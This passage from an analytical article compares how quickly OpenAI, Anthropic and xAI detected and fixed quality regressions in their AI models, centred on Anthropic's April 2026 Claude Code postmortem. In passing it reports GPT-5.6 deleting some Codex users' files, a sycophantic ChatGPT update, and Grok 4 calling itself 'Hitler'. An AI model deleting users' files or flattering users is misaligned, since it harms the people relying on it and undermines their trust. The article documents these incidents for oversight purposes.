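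Independent testing didn't settle whether GPT-5.5 had got worse. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* repeated 21 programming tasks with the model and compared the results with an earlier run. On one measure, four tasks got worse and two got better. If each change had been equally likely to be for better or worse, at least four of the six would have been for the worse about a third of the time.

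Detection times can't be calculated for two other problems that OpenAI admitted. Altman said the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of ChatGPT 5.2, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*, but he described a choice of priorities rather than a faulty update. Sottiaux's July 2026 statement, quoted in Willison (2026), explains why GPT-5.6 had deleted some Codex users' files but not when the deletions began or stopped.

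### Anthropic's promises and the Claude Code complaints of 2026

After the three bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating user reports. It had already added a test for unexpected characters, such as Thai in an English answer, to its release process.

The next documented faults came within six months. In a postmortem of 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. Anthropic gave dates but not times of day, so each exposure time could be off by up to a day.

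| Change | Start | End | Exposure time | Promised measure that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | None, because Anthropic made the change knowingly |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Better tools for investigating user reports |
| Prompt limiting the length of Claude's text | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | More sensitive evaluations |

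The first change was a product decision. Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, and at the "high" setting it sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was much faster and slightly less intelligent, so Anthropic made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. People soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The 34 days Anthropic took to reverse the decision shouldn't count as a detection delay.

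The second change contained an ordinary bug. At every turn, Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently processed conversations, which makes the next turn cheaper and faster, and deletes the cached copies after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after more than an hour has lost the cached copy anyway, so Anthropic tried to make resuming cheaper by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

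The bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn. If a user took a lunch break after 20 turns and then worked for 30 more, Claude had access to at most its latest block of reasoning during those 30 turns. It became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

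Continuous evaluations would probably have missed this bug, because benchmarks rarely pause mid-session. Anthropic also missed it in code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic wrote that finding and confirming the cause took over a week, so staff were probably investigating by 3 April, eight days after the bug appeared. It went undetected for at most 15 days.

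The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction at once. It had been live for four days, and by the thresholds in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab's outside tracker would have needed more than a week to establish a drop that small.

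This fault was the shortest of the three and the only one that Anthropic's own evaluations exposed. A sensitive enough test existed, but Anthropic hadn't run it before the release. Engineers ran it later, while they were already looking for the cause of complaints about other faults, so the test didn't prompt the investigation.

For the other two changes, Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. The most detailed public evidence came in early April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied to a detailed user analysis, probably hers, that one suspected change only hid Claude's reasoning from the screen. His explanation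 is compatible with the postmortem, in which Anthropic blames other changes. This may even be the display change that hid the caching bug from Anthropic's testers.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints, which were national news by 14 April. Anthropic had pointed critics to its public changelog (Fortune, 2026), and it published the full explanation nine days after Nolan's article. By then, four weeks had passed since the caching bug was introduced and 13 days since it was fixed.

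Anthropic started investigating sooner in 2026 than in 2025. It began examining complaints in early March 2026, probably within a week of the change to reasoning effort, whereas it opened the 2025 investigation at least 16 days after the first bug appeared. The early start helped less than it might have because the reports were again hard to tell from normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on.

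Anthropic apparently noticed another fault sooner, in January 2026. A member of the Claude Code team wrote that the company had introduced a problem on 26 January and reversed it on 28 January, as soon as they found it, but did not say what caused it. This fault is unlikely to explain the monthly fall of about 4% that qwesr123 reported from MarginLab's tracker that week, because Claude's pass rate would have had to drop by about 60 points on both days to produce it. Either something else was also wrong or the fall was partly chance.

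### Nothing comparable from xAI

xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team in May 2025, and in July Grok's next failure lasted 16 hours. A week later the company repaired the fault that made Grok 4 give its surname as "Hitler". Willison reproduced the new instruction, which told the model that outside sources "cannot be trusted" about its identity and that it should not search for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked". It didn't say when the wrong answers began or when staff noticed them. They can't have started before 8 July, when the posts that Grok was finding first appeared, so the fault was at most a week old when xAI announced the repair on 15 July.

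xAI doesn't appear to have published a dated account of any later failure that it traced to a prompt or a code change, although one may exist that attracted little attention. Without such an account, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring team has made a difference.

### Did the delays fall?

The published record doesn't show that later regressions have been noticed sooner. OpenAI took longer to catch the later sycophancy problem than the earlier gibberish one. Anthropic's three faults in 2026 affected users for 34, 15 and 4 days. Its three bugs in 2025 did so for roughly 30 to 42, 8 and 10 days in the models where it confirmed them. The two sets overlap and are too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if all three later faults had been shorter than all three earlier ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

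More cases of the same kind wouldn't necessarily show whether companies are noticing regressions sooner, because better monitoring changes which faults become public. If a company catches a bad update while only a few users have it, it will probably never write a postmortem. As it gets better at finding subtle faults, it will also uncover some months-old ones that it would once have missed. Both effects would make the published delays longer even as the company improved.

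Progress might be slow because most of the promised tests target the kind of fault that has just occurred. Anthropic added a test for stray characters after Claude produced stray Thai ones, and after a bad prompt it promised to test every prompt change. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the sycophantic update, but its next well-documented fault was unwanted mentions of goblins. Such tests should prevent repeats, but later faults have tended to take new forms. A few promises are broader. Anthropic now says that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will trial any change that might make Claude less intelligent, then release it gradually. Both measures could expose faults that nobody has thought to test for.

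Faults that produce error messages leave a much better record. OpenAI (2026) reported that a change to its traffic routing overloaded part of ChatGPT on 14 July 2026 from about 4:39 p.m. to 5:19 p.m. California time. Service recovered after engineers reversed the change. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 lasted at least 30 days because the misrouted requests still got answers. If the companies all recorded in the same way when each quality fault began, was noticed and ended, including faults they caught early, a few years of records would show whether they were noticing faults sooner.
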